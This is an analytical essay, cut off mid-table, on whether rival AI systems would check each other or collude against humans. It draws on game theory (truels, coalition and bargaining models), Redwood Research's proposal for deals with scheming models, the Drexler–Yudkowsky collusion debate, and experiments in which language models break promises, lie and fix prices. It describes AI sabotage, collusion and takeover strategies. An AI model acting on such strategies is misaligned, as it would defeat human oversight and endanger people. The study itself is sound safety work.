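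For AI systems that watch each other, the important number is how often two of them miss the same thing, which depends only partly on the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared pairs of 15 openly available models. They used simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it took a claim to be true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly.

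Each model's own error rate strongly affects how often two watchers miss the same fault. If each misses 20 per cent of faults, 4 per cent will get past both when their errors are unrelated, 8.2 per cent when the correlation is 0.26, and 9.8 per cent when it is 0.36. If each missed only 10 per cent, about 4.2 per cent would get past both even at a correlation of 0.36.

Developers might still gain something by choosing rivals for their differences. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shrink their answers together. Pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families of tests. When groups of five voted, groups chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen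 at random. The gain is modest, and the tests did not involve models acting as agents. Tieman and Markou warn that the number of agents, providers or model families is a poor guide to whether a population will fail together. They cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of the agents refused.

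### How concentrated the market is

A count of developers can mislead in another way, because one of them may have nearly all the customers. Economists correct for this by squaring each company's market share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Two companies that split the market evenly count as 2, but two with 90 and 10 per cent of it count as about 1.2.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) applied this measure to OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers whose models customers used rose 2.7-fold. More developers also came close to the leader in quality, as judged by people comparing models' answers. Both changes are encouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid a single winner, although OpenRouter handles only part of AI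 use.

Raman and colleagues also found that developers kept some distinct strengths. Models from Google and Meta were relatively better at creative writing and long conversations than at coding and mathematics, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic had a different profile. This is compatible with the results on shared errors, since one model can write better than its rival and both can still misread the same legal question. The differences between developers grew at first but have since shrunk.

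Market share is a poor measure of strength in a conflict. A developer may not sell its most capable system, and ten developers with equal shares could all rent computing power from one company, which could cut off any of them.

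## Whether unequal strengths hold a standoff together

A developer has little say over how alike the market's models are, but it can decide how strong each of its own systems is. Staggering their capabilities leaves humans with some weaker systems that they understand better. The strategic argument for staggering is that a system in the middle may protect those below it because it expects to be the next victim of the system above.

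### The weakest shooter in a three-way duel

Game theorists often study unequal rivals through a duel with three shooters. The players fire in turn, each choosing a target, and the last one alive wins. Unlike in the gladiator contest, a strong player can miss, and winning a fight does not weaken the winner.

Suppose H hits one time in three, B hits two times in three, and A never misses. H fires first, then B, then A, and so on. While both are alive, A and B aim at each other, because each would rather face H afterwards. Once two players remain, a shooter with accuracy *x* who fires first at an opponent with accuracy *y* wins with probability

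x / (x + y − xy)

So H, firing first, beats B three times in seven and beats A one time in three. H's opening shot can go three ways:

- If H deliberately misses, B fires at A. Two times in three B hits, and H gets the first shot at B. Otherwise A kills B, and H gets one shot at A. H's chance of winning is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.397.
- If H aims at A and hits, B fires next, and H survives that duel only one time in seven. Counting the times H misses anyway, the chance is 0.312.
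- If H aims at B and hits, A kills H. H can win only by failing to hit, and the chance is 0.265.

H does best by missing on purpose, because that gives H the first shot at whoever survives. H is then the most likely to win, ahead of B at 0.381 and A at 0.222. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* gives a similar case with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The weakest player holds fire until one of the others is out and wins 48 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the best shot and 19 per cent for the middle one.

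The order of fire matters a good deal. If a random draw picks each shooter, H can't count on getting the first shot at the survivor, so H should fire at the strongest opponent instead of missing on purpose. With the same accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the weakest player still has the best chance of surviving, but it is only 37 per cent.

The advantage is small for a very weak party. Amengual and Toral point out in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* that players who pick targets at random in this version win in proportion to their accuracy. If everyone aims at their most accurate opponent, H's chance is that proportional share multiplied by 1 + *a*/(*a* + *h*), where *a* and *h* are the accuracies of A and H. The multiplier is always below 2. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, H's chance rises from 22 to 36 per cent. If H's accuracy is only 0.05, its chance nearly doubles, from 2.7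 to 5.3 per cent, but H will still almost certainly lose.

H also needs A and B to keep treating each other as the main threat. In Amengual and Toral's example with accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, if both stronger players aim at H first, H's chance drops to at most 8.5 per cent. In some versions of the duel, the two stronger players can force H to shoot by holding their fire, and A then becomes the favourite.

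All of these duels end with one winner, whereas a standoff requires everyone to hold back. *Quantum two and three person duels* notes that players are most clearly reluctant to fire when all three are perfect shots, because whoever fires first kills one opponent and leaves the other free to fire back. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) analyses perfect shots who want above all to survive, and then to have as few surviving opponents as possible. It finds that if the number of rounds is fixed in advance, it is never an equilibrium for all three to hold fire throughout. The last player to shoot can do so without fear of return fire, so the others have reason to act earlier. If everyone fires simultaneously over two or more rounds, nobody survives.

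When three players decide simultaneously whether to shoot, all of them can survive if they can enforce an agreement not to. If they can't, a known final round is dangerous. The date on which a developer plans to retire an AI system could be such a round for that system.

### The fear of being next

In 2008 and 2009, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out how the fear of being eliminated next can hold a ruling group together. In their theory, any coalition stronger than everyone outside it can eliminate the outsiders. A stronger group among the survivors can then eliminate the rest, and nobody can make a binding promise to stop.

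In a group of three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two can eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weakest member therefore refuses to join either of the others, and the middle one refuses to join the strongest. No pair forms and all three survive, even though they have good reason to distrust one another.

Humans are protected for the same reason when A, B and H have strengths of 5, 4 and 2, since B would have to face A alone if H were gone.

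The standoff requires unequal strengths. If the powers are 4, 4 and 5, the two 4s can safely remove the 5, because neither can then eliminate the other.

*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives an example with four members, A, B, C and D, whose powers are 20, 11, 7 and 3. A is slightly weaker than the other three combined (21). If A helps to remove any one of them, it will outweigh the other two and can eliminate them as well, so nobody joins A. B, C and D could remove A together, but B would then outweigh C and D combined, so C and D refuse and all four members survive.

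If the humans are the 3, they are safe because the 11 and the 7 cannot restrain the 20 without them. But the 20 needs to grow by only a little over 5 per cent to beat the other three combined. The balance is also upset if the weakest member grows from 3 to 5. The three smaller members can then remove the 20 and coexist, since 11 is less than 7 + 5.

Smaller gaps in strength may leave humans out. Suppose AI systems A, B and C have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and humans have 2. The three AI systems can eliminate the humans and still keep each other in check, because 5 is less than 4 + 3. B, C and the humans could also eliminate A and hold together afterwards. If the survivors divide everything in proportion to strength, B and C would each gain more from eliminating A than from eliminating the humans, because A has more to take. That is encouraging for humans, but it means the strongest AI system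 is eliminated, and nothing in the theory makes all four safe.

More generally, humans can form a lasting group with two AI systems only if the gap in strength between those two is smaller than humans' own strength. Otherwise the stronger system could eliminate its partners. The same condition, A − B < H, makes humans pivotal between two rivals. A developer designing a ladder would therefore have to either keep some of its steps smaller than humans' strength or make the top system so strong that the others need human help to restrain it.

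### When the stronger side can lose

In the theory of Acemoglu and his colleagues, the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn change that. Three parties have shares of strength that add up to 1, and in peace each enjoys a benefit equal to its share. If an attacker of strength *a* fights a defender of strength *d*, the attacker wins with probability

aᵏ / (aᵏ + dᵏ)

The number *k* measures how reliably strength decides a fight. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three if *k* is 1, and four times in five if *k* is 2. If *k* is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. The losing side loses everything, and the third party may join either side or stay out.

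Once only two parties remain, they almost always fight on. With shares of 60 and 40 per cent and *k* at 2, the stronger party has a 69 per cent chance of taking everything, which is better than keeping its 60 per cent. When *k* is below 1, the weaker party gains by attacking. The exception is when *k* is exactly 1, and neither party gains. These results assume that fighting destroys nothing and that both parties are indifferent to risk.

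Allies therefore know they will fight each other after winning, but they may still attack. With shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and *k* at 2, the two weaker parties together beat the strongest with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.692. If they win, each has an even chance against the other, so by attacking each can expect a share of 0.346 instead of the 0.3 it has in peace.

Wider gaps remove this danger but leave others. With shares of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, the weakest party refuses to help the middle one against the strongest, because it would probably lose the second fight. Whether the peace holds also depends on every other possible attack. The table gives the attacker's chance of ending up with everything or, for joint attacks, that chance for the partner with less to gain.

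| Attack | What the third party does | Chance | Share in peace | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest and middle on strongest | Defends | 0.147 (weakest) | 0.20 | No |
| Weakest and strongest on middle | Defends | 0.128 (weakest) | 0.20 | No |
| Middle and strongest on weakest | Defends | 0.355 (middle) | 0.35 | Just |
| Strongest on middle | Stays out | 0.520 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Strongest on weakest | Joins the weakest | 0.401 | 0.45 | No |
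| Middle on strongest | Stays out | 0.284 | 0.35 | No |
| Middle on weakest | Stays out | 0.284 | 0.35 | No |
| Weakest on strongest | Joins the weakest | 0.147 | 0.20 | No |
| Weakest on middle | Stays out | 0.041 | 0.20 | No |

The middle party gains narrowly by helping the strongest against the weakest, even though it will probably lose to the strongest afterwards. The strongest also gains by attacking the middle party without help, because the weakest prefers to wait and fight the winner.

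With *k* at 2, no other division of strength does better. If the strongest party has more than half of the total strength, it gains by attacking both others at once. If its share is between 0.4 and 0.5, it gains by attacking the middle party while the weakest stays out. If its share is 0.4 or less, the middle party gains by helping the strongest against the weakest.

Some standoffs survive at other values of *k*. With shares of 0.22, 0.29 and 0.49 and *k* at 1.2, no party gains from any attack. But the middle party would lose only half a percentage point by joining the strongest, and the strongest would gain by attacking both others at once if its share rose from 0.49 to 0.51.

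Polborn and Polborn conclude that stable cases are rare. They generally require clear differences in strength and fights that are neither too predictable nor too random, and most occur where the two weaker parties together are barely stronger than the strongest. Stable cases may be even rarer than the two conclude. In one example they call stable, the parties have shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and *k* is 2.2. By their own payoff formulas, however, the strongest would gain by attacking the middle party alone. The weakest would do better to stay out, leaving the strongest with a 0.603 chance of beating both opponents in turn.

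The model also shows that the weakest member can't always keep the peace by refusing to join an attack, as it can in the theory of Acemoglu and his colleagues. The parties again have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and *k* is set at 8 so that the stronger side nearly always wins. If the 4 attacks the 5 without asking anyone, the 3 can no longer choose peace. Staying out gives the 3 less than a 3 per cent chance of taking everything, because it would probably have to fight the 5. Joining the 4 raises that chance to about 9 per cent, so the 3 joins, which gives the 4 an 85 per cent chance of taking everything. Humans could be dragged into a war between AI systems in the same way, on the side of a system that would probably turn on them next.

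Costly wars make two survivors more likely to leave each other alone, but that can be bad for the third party. Polborn and Polborn add war costs to the case with shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, making fights between equals the most destructive. The strongest then gains by attacking the weakest, and the middle party stays out because it no longer expects to be attacked next. If two AI systems could devastate each other, they might keep the peace between themselves and take what humans have. The middle system defends humans because it fears the strongest, so a reliable peace between the two systems would remove that protection.

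### An earlier model and its successor

Developers build AI systems in generations, so a model's successor may threaten it. Suppose a developer has a misaligned model that is too weak to seize power, and is building a stronger one that may also be misaligned but with different goals. The earlier model can help either its successor or humans.

*Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how humans might win that choice. In its fictional scenario, a misaligned model has automated software engineering at a leading company by March 2028. The model quietly sabotages some safety research, but it can't take over, so it never tries. The company never learns of the model's goals and in December deploys a successor that does take over.

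The company could instead have offered the earlier model a deal. A foundation would hold money for the model to spend on its own aims, as long as it did nothing harmful with it. In return, the model would stop its sabotage, demonstrate how it can deceive its overseers, and report the security flaws it knows about and any signals its copies use to collude. Most of the money would stay in the foundation until the world was stable and better tools could show whether the model had kept the deal.

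Redwood Research is considering models with less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, whether directly or through a successor. Such a model has poor alternatives to negotiating with humans. A successor's takeover helps it only if the successor also furthers its goals. The two might happen to share goals, but training could produce many different ones. The earlier model might try to shape its successor secretly, but its developers had already failed to shape a model as they wanted, with more freedom to work. Or it might hope for a reward after the takeover, but the successor doesn't exist yet and can't promise anything, whereas humans can negotiate now.

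An earlier paper, *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, expresses the model's choice as an inequality. Let *C* be the value to the model of the compensation humans offer, and *T* the value to it of a takeover by other AIs. Let *p* be humans' chance of winning even if the model works against them, and *d* the amount by which its help would raise that chance. The model should side with humans if

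C × p > (T − C) × d

Suppose *p* is 0.7. A model that can change humans' chance by 1 percentage point should accept an offer worth about 1.4 per cent of what a takeover is worth to it. If it can change that chance by 20 points, the offer needs to be worth about 22 per cent. Early models can therefore be won over with much smaller offers than later ones.

If the model expects the same compensation from the AIs that take over, humans have to offer it 2.4 per cent instead of 1.4. If humans' chance of winning is only 50 per cent, their offer has to be worth as much to the model as the takeover. Negotiating first helps humans less once the model thinks they will probably lose.

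The paper also suggests lowering *T* by making successive generations differ in their goals. Developers could vary the random starting values, the order of the training data or the design of the network, while still trying to give every generation the same human-friendly goals. If that failed, the generations would be less likely to end up with the same wrong goals. Nobody knows whether a cheap method exists, because the tasks that models train on may make their goals similar anyway.

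The most serious objection is that the model may not believe the offer. Polborn and Polborn's parties turn on their allies after every victory because no promise binds them. Humans might likewise discard the earlier model once they no longer needed its help, so the proposal works only if they can commit themselves in a way that members of a junta can't. Because AI systems have no legal standing to enforce a contract, Redwood Research suggests having independent trustees hold the money. It also suggests keeping small promises now to build a record. But developers regularly give models false information in tests and prompts, and a model that knows this has reason to suspect another trick. A company could adopt a marker that only it can produce, and never lie to a model when the marker is present.

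Negotiating is risky for the model because it reveals its goals to people who will remember the conversation, while it may forget. The company also has to make sure the model keeps to the agreement in other conversations, perhaps by training it on documents about the deal. Some models might accept a deal without having any hidden goals to reveal. Rewarding confessions during training would make this worse, because it would teach every model to confess. Redwood Research would therefore generally pay only models that really were scheming and could help.

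These difficulties are substantial, and nobody has shown that such a deal works with a model that has dangerous goals. Still, trying one seems to require little compared with the value of a truthful warning. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* presents compensation as an extra defence and offers a guess that it is 100 to 1,000 times less important than alignment. It also predicts that compensation will work best for models at roughly human level. Stronger systems that could take over together might find it easier to trust each other, especially if they could communicate secretly or prove their commitments by changing their own code.

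### Keeping the steps in place

A developer has to keep maintaining a ladder after setting it up. If a weaker system catches up with the one above it, the two may become equals that can safely unite against the strongest, like the two 4s facing a 5. A developer also controls only its own systems, and a competitor's release could suddenly fill a gap in the ladder or open one.

Suppose a developer begins with three AI systems with strengths of 5, 4 and 3.2, each 25 per cent stronger than the one below, while humans have a strength of 2. If the developer improves only the top system, by 25 per cent each generation, its third new version has a strength of 9.8. The other two systems and humans have a combined strength of 9.2, so the top system can beat them all at once.

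The developer could instead move the whole ladder up, adding a new top system each generation and retiring the weakest. This keeps the proportions the same, but humans have to learn to trust a new set of watchers each time. A system due for retirement also has a known last round, unless the developer can credibly promise to preserve it or reward it later.

Meanwhile the gaps between the AI systems grow in absolute size. The smallest starts at 0.8 and reaches 2.4 after five new generations, when the systems' strengths are about 15.3, 12.2 and 9.8. That gap is larger than humans' entire strength. By the reasoning of Acemoglu and his colleagues, if any two of the AI systems then sided with humans against the third, the stronger of the two could afterwards eliminate its partners. The unequal strengths would no longer protect humans, because the three AI systems could remove them and still restrain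 each other, with the strongest weaker than the other two combined.

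## Why rival AI systems might settle with each other

Even if unequal AI systems could remove humans and still restrain each other, they would first have to agree to do so. Political scientists have studied such agreements, and why they fail, mainly in the case of war.

### What rivals gain by not fighting

Wars are costly, so two enemies who expect a certain result could both do better by agreeing to something close to it without a fight. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this argument precise. Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both prefer peace if

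p − a < A's share < p + b

Suppose AI systems A and B are competing for a prize worth 1. If each has an even chance of winning and would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, then any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. Making A much stronger shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win nine times in ten, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.

The model assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that they can divide whatever is in dispute. Fearon thinks they usually can, because rivals can compensate each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. AI systems could divide computing power by the minute.

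A and B can each get more from a settlement if they also take someone else's property. Suppose humans hold another 0.2. If A and B take it and split everything evenly, each gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. Whether this also makes agreement easier depends on what would happen to the humans' 0.2 in a war. If the winner would take it anyway, fighting is worth 0.5 to each side, and A's share of a settlement can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, a range no wider than before. But if humans could keep their property from the winner, fighting is still worth only 0.4, and the range is wider, from 0.4 to 0.8. A and B therefore have an extra reason not to fight each other if humans could hold off a weakened winner.

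Humans can make offers too. With strengths of 5, 4 and 2, any two parties can beat the third. Suppose A and B agree to divide the total of 11, with 6 for A and 5 for B. Humans could offer B 6 and keep 5. A could then offer humans 6, and the bidding could continue indefinitely, because whoever is left out can always offer one of the others more. The strengths alone don't determine that humans lose. Humans would lose if A could hold B to a promise but couldn't hold humans to one, or if A and B could close their deal before humans heard about it.

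### Why rivals fight anyway

If a better deal nearly always exists, something must stop rivals from reaching it. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. Rivals may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 65 per cent. If fighting would use up resources worth 0.1 to each side, each demands at least 0.55, and no division can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each side gains by seeming stronger than it is. Before the war of 1904, many Russians underestimated Japan's army. Japan could not correct them by announcing its strength, because Russia had no reason to believe the claim, and revealing its war plans would have made them less likely to work. An AI system that had found a flaw in its rival's software would be in a similar position, because demonstrating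 the flaw would let the rival repair it.

Trust becomes a problem when power is shifting. Suppose the disputed resources yield 1 unit of value a year, and each year counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. Fighting a war would reduce B's total by 1. A and B are equally strong now, but from next year A would win 80 per cent of the time. If B fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If B waits, it can get at most 1 this year, even if A gives it everything. From next year, A has to leave B only as much as B could then get by fighting, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so B does better to fight now.

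A would promise B better terms to avoid the war, but nothing would hold A to that promise once it was stronger. So B attacks, even though both agree about who is stronger and A may never have intended to attack. In this example, B has reason to attack even if A's chance of winning will rise only from 50 to about 57 per cent.

The advantage of a surprise attack can also make peace impossible to keep. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each rather shoot the other in the back than live in peace. If striking first gives either side a 65 per cent chance of winning, then after allowing for losses from fighting, each needs at least 0.55 of the stakes to hold back, and no division can give both that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have often caused wars between states. They may be more common between AI systems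 that can disable each other in seconds.

Powell (2006) links both problems to large, rapid shifts in power and to disputes over things that confer power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Chips and data centres also confer power, so if B gives up a data centre to settle with A, it will be weaker when A asks for the next one.

### A peace that leaves humans alone

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because test scores don't translate into odds of military victory, the weapons would be new, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. He also expects sudden shifts in power, as AI systems gain abilities unexpectedly or help improve themselves. Most of this also applies to conflict between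 two AI systems, which gives some reason to doubt that they would settle.

Another of Goldstein's reasons, however, implies that rival AI systems might find it easier to reach an understanding with each other than with humans. Enemies often limit a war by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, without discussing them. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They work best if both sides have the same kind of thing to lose. An AI system may have no cities or civilians to spare in return for sparing ours, but two AI systems would both have data centres and copies of themselves.

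Two of Goldstein's remedies are also a problem for anyone who relies on rivalry between AI systems. He wants better measurement of AI capabilities, so that opponents agree about who would win, and limits on how fast those capabilities grow. Both would make war between A and B less likely, but they would also make it easier for A and B to agree on how to divide what humans hold. However, he also suggests building AI systems on very different designs to make it harder for them to act together. In Schelling's example, a man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty is safe as long as the mob cannot coordinate.

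Keeping rival AI systems from settling with each other is risky, because most things that prevent a settlement also make war more likely. Humans could suffer badly in that war whichever side they chose. They need a peaceful standoff, in which the two systems can leave each other alone but can't agree to seize power together. This may be possible, because leaving things as they are requires few new promises. A joint seizure requires both systems to act, perhaps at the same moment, and each has to trust the other not to exploit the opportunity.

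Current models don't reliably even keep the peace with each other. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* describes simulated nuclear crises between three models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all of the games.

### Children governing a city of sociopaths

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI systems capable enough to matter would probably collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they picture a city of sociopaths supposedly governed by a few children. The sociopaths begin in feuding factions, which suits the children. The children also use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this arrangement to last only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

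They add that the stakes would be unusually high if humans were using misaligned AIs to help build a superintelligence that serves humans, because success would permanently end the misaligned AIs' chances of taking control. In the analogy, the children are asking the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever, and the sociopaths will search hardest for a way to cooperate with each other just before the ritual succeeds.

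Suppose humans are like children holding a chest that rival factions of sociopaths, the AI systems, could seize. This analogy is a good objection to offering AI systems any reward that humans cannot defend, but it is less convincing about what happens after the seizure. The factions would still have to divide the reward, and one that expects to lose that fight may prefer to leave humans in charge. To settle with each other, the AI systems would need some way to commit to a deal that they lacked while they were feuding.

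A and B could build a common successor, a new system whose goals were a weighted sum of their own. They would check that it had those goals, then give it all their resources and power. If A and B were evenly matched, a weight of about one half for each might suit both. Neither could break the agreement later, because neither would have any power left. Humans could not join, because nobody knows how to write human values into such a sum or check that a system holds them.

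A merger would solve the problem of trust, but it would be hard to carry out. A and B would each have to specify their own goals exactly, even though training had produced those goals in a form that nobody could read. The misaligned systems would in effect have to solve the same alignment problem that their developers had failed to solve. Each would also want to bias the successor toward its own goals, and whichever handed over its data centres first would have no protection if the other broke the agreement. The first systems to become dangerous might not be able to manage all this, though far more capable ones might.

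Reading each other's code would help rival AI systems settle only if the code were readable and not written to mislead. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has language models write short programs to play games for them, and opponents can read each program before choosing their later strategies. One set of instructions tells a model that it can use the code's logic or presentation to mislead its opponent. These short programs are also much easier to inspect than a large neural network.

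Rival AI systems might settle with each other without any elaborate arrangement. Oligarchs who hate each other can still exploit a country together, and colonial powers with a long history of war have cooperated against the people they colonised. This may be because the strong talk to each other more often than to the weak, and understand each other better. Suppose a villager offers to help one colonial power trap another. The offer is attractive, but the two powers meet many times before either sees the villager again. During those meetings, the second power picks up hints, guesses the plan and makes a better offer, and the villager isn't there to reply. Humans could be in the villager's position, since AI systems could exchange thousands of proposals while humans were still reading the first.

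This explains how humans could lose three-way bidding even if their offers were good, because the two fastest negotiators would reach a deal first. But speed doesn't make a boast believable or a promise binding. Colonial powers also often fought each other, with local allies on both sides, though those allies seldom ended up better off. The argument is most convincing where the only obstacle to a deal is working out its terms.

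### Conditions that make collusion fail

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that developers can choose conditions in which even very capable AI systems would fail to collude. He thinks collusion is harder when it requires many participants and a single defector can ruin it. It's also harder when the systems have different histories and opposed goals, can communicate only through a few narrow channels, make single decisions instead of a long series, and know different facts about their situation.

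He thinks ordinary engineering already favours such arrangements. Several AI systems would compete to propose plans, others would compete to criticise them, and humans would choose among the plans. Specialised systems would then carry out the work while other systems monitored them. Each system could be a fixed model that kept no memory of earlier tasks.

A plot among AI systems is more likely to be reported if each system decides independently. As a rough example, suppose 20 systems must all stay silent for a plot to succeed, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The plot goes unreported 36 per cent of the time if they decide independently, but 95 per cent of the time if they are copies that always decide alike. Systems from different companies probably fall in between, since the leading models already make many of the same mistakes.

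The reward needed to get a system to report a plot also depends on how many systems are involved. Suppose the plot would win a prize worth 100, to be split evenly. With 20 independent systems, each can expect about 1.9 from joining, so a reward of 2 is enough to get one to report it. With two, each can expect 47.5, so the reward would have to be larger than that.

These figures rest on the assumption that one warning stops the plot. If the other plotters could still take the treasure chest after someone informed on them, both the reward and the warning would be worthless. Drexler and the pair who imagined the city of sociopaths therefore disagree partly about whether humans could still do anything about a plot once warned.

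Drexler claims that some arrangements of AI systems would prevent them from colluding. Yudkowsky objected that if twenty entities much smarter than humans could all do better by cooperating, it is somewhat arrogant to suppose that a human design will make them defect. He argued that each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those that would do the same, but that humans couldn't predict the AIs well enough to take part. Drexler replied that ruling out a whole class of designs requires something close to a theorem. An example of one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him, because he claims only that some would work.

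Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate with each other, and asked what humans could do with them before somebody built stronger ones a few months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could help plan and test defences, and that humans would have the first move and far more resources than a later attacker. This would make his method temporary, and it would have to produce working defences before it stopped being reliable.

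Others in the debate disagreed about whether AI systems with unrelated goals have anything to gain from each other. Even if both want the whole universe, a human threat to switch both off gives them a common interest, because each would prefer an even chance of ruling to a certain shutdown. Humans who want to keep the two from settling would therefore do better to use their leverage against one at a time. Systems with exactly opposite goals would have no common interest, since anything bad for one would be good for the other. But Yudkowsky doubted that developers could build such a pair with current methods and thought it dangerous to try.

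Drexler's strongest assumption is that humans still control the arrangement. His conditions apply to components that humans connect, limit and restart. They are much harder to impose on a few rival systems that own data centres, remember past dealings and can contact each other whenever they like. Those circumstances are close to the ones he lists as helping collusion. His argument works well for auditors inside one company, but it applies less to an open contest between powerful AIs.

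### What language models do with promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. The players negotiate before each set of moves, but they don't have to keep their word. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play it. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. The players negotiated for three rounds before each set of moves, and games stopped at the game year 1925 if nobody had won.

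Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises made by four models, over eight games each. They had other language models pick out the promises and judge whether the next moves kept them. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise.

| Share of promises broken | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support another's units |
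|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

The models mostly kept promises to leave others alone and mostly broke promises to attack together. This is better than the reverse for humans who depend on a standoff, because AI systems that wanted to seize human property would need to keep their promises to attack together.

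But some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. A failure to act counted as a broken promise, and the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders in the main test. Orders to support another unit were especially error-prone. The judging models also agreed on only 84 per cent of messages in a check of 50. More competent systems might keep more promises because they made fewer errors.

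As a model gained territory, it increasingly rated the other powers as enemies, with Claude Opus 4 the only exception. OpenAI's o3 nevertheless stayed on good terms with its neighbours while building a large army. With negotiations, o3 led Kimi K2 by 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. When Duffy and colleagues removed the negotiations, the lead grew to 3.1 points. They suspect that o3 had held back from taking its allies' territory. If so, diplomacy restrained a strong player somewhat, although this is only one pair of models.

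The instructions partly determined whether anyone won outright. Playing France, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with plain prompts and 9 of 10 after Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to demand constant attack. An operator who wants to win could therefore end a standoff between AI systems by changing only the prompts.

Alliances against a common enemy were also easy to disturb. In another experiment, all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to win them over. Outright lies improved a power's attitude towards Turkey in 11 per cent of attempts, and a fake administrator's command did so in 31 per cent. All the targets were copies of Mistral Small, so a more capable model might have resisted.

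Other games reward betrayal more directly. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises out of self-interest. John Nash and three other game theorists designed the four-player game So Long Sucker in 1950. Winning it eventually requires betraying an ally. *So Long Sucker*, a post about an experiment from January 2026, describes 162 games between four models. In short games of about 17 turns, OpenAI's GPT-OSS won 67 per cent and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9 per cent. In games of about 54 turns, Gemini won 90 per cent and GPT-OSS won 10 per cent.

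The rules always produce a single winner, so these figures don't measure how often a contest would stay undecided. They show that making a game about three times as long can reverse which player dominates, so a balancer that judged the rivals by short contests could help the wrong one. Win rates in a four-player game also depend on the skill of the other players. People who later played against AI opponents won most of the time.

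Models can form sides over something as slight as a label. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a game in which 12 agents vote to remove each other, with at least eight votes needed for each removal, until no more than three are left. The experimenters tell each agent which family of models it belongs to, sometimes falsely. In one transcript, a GPT model that had been told it was one of Google's Gemma models proposed a campaign to cut the GPT faction from three members to two. This is a single example, but the agent clearly took sides by its label rather than its actual origin. Developers who hope that AIs from different companies will stay rivals should not assume that an AI's company has much effect on which side it takes.

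### Sellers that raise prices without talking

The clearest evidence that AI systems settle at other people's expense comes from simulated markets, where AI sellers face the same temptation to cheat as the volunteers who played competing firms. Suppose a seller earns 10 a month while everyone cooperates. If it alone cuts its price, it earns 14 that month, but the others then retaliate and it earns 6 every month after that. Cooperating is worthwhile if the seller values next month's profit at least half as much as this month's. A short-sighted seller will therefore cheat, and so will one whose rivals can't see what it charges.

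Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents set prices repeatedly and saw their own sales and profits, but did not know how demand worked. Nobody told them to collude. The experimenters made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit, and gave some agents less information about rivals' past prices.

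| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
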